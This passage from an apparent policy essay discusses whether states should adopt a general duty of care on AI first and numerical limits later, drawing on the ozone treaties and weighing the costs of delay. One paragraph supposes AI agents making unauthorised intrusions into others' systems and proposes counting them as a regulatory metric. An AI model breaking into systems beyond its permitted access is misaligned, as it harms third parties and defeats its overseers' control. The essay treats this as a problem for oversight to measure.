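Some supporters of a duty of care would accept that it postpones the argument about numbers and say that this is useful. Governments that cannot agree on a limit today may agree after several years of assessing the same dangers and comparing results. Tabak thinks it is a mistake to judge the opinion by its first months, because advisory opinions are not written for quick results. Shetye, Campos and Schnakenberg quote Vanuatu's legal counsel, Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh, as saying that the resolution of May 2026 creates a framework for matters that the court "left for political actors to take forward". The Assembly will return to the subject in the session that opens in September 2028.

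The ozone treaties are the best precedent for agreeing on a general duty first and numerical limits later. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, governments promised to take appropriate measures to protect the ozone layer and to co-operate on research, but set no limits on any chemical. The convention gave them an agreed place to bring evidence and negotiate limits. Two years later, in the Montreal Protocol, they agreed to halve their production and use of the main ozone-destroying gases by the end of the 1990s, with ten more years for developing countries. They later tightened this to a complete phase-out, and every UN member has joined.

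But those numbers were tonnes of gas, and nobody had to agree on a tolerable probability of skin cancer. If shared practice on AI produces numbers, they will probably also measure things people can count. Suppose the leading developers had to report every unauthorised intrusion by their agents in the same format. After a few years, regulators would know how often agents break into other people's systems per million tasks, and governments could agree on a maximum rate. They could also agree on a minimum period of testing before release, or a deadline of, say, 72 hours for warning a foreign victim. A state could accept limits like these without deciding how likely an AI catastrophe is.

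A fixed limit on the probability of catastrophe is much less likely to develop in this way, because there would be no comparable record to count. Better tests might narrow the disagreement between experts, or widen it by revealing new dangers.

Delay also has disadvantages. Governments took 23 years to move from the first climate treaty to the Paris Agreement's temperature goals, while a frontier model can be out of date within a year. States that dislike a customary rule on AI can use the time to record their objections. Practice also develops where AI companies are based, so the early standards may be the ones that American companies chose for themselves under the White House accord. Peru would then be asked to accept a level of care as common practice, though it had no part in setting it.

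Waiting to set a limit makes sense when it depends on data nobody has yet, provided states require assessments, incident reports and warnings in the meantime. Otherwise, governments would collect very little evidence and be no closer to agreeing on one.
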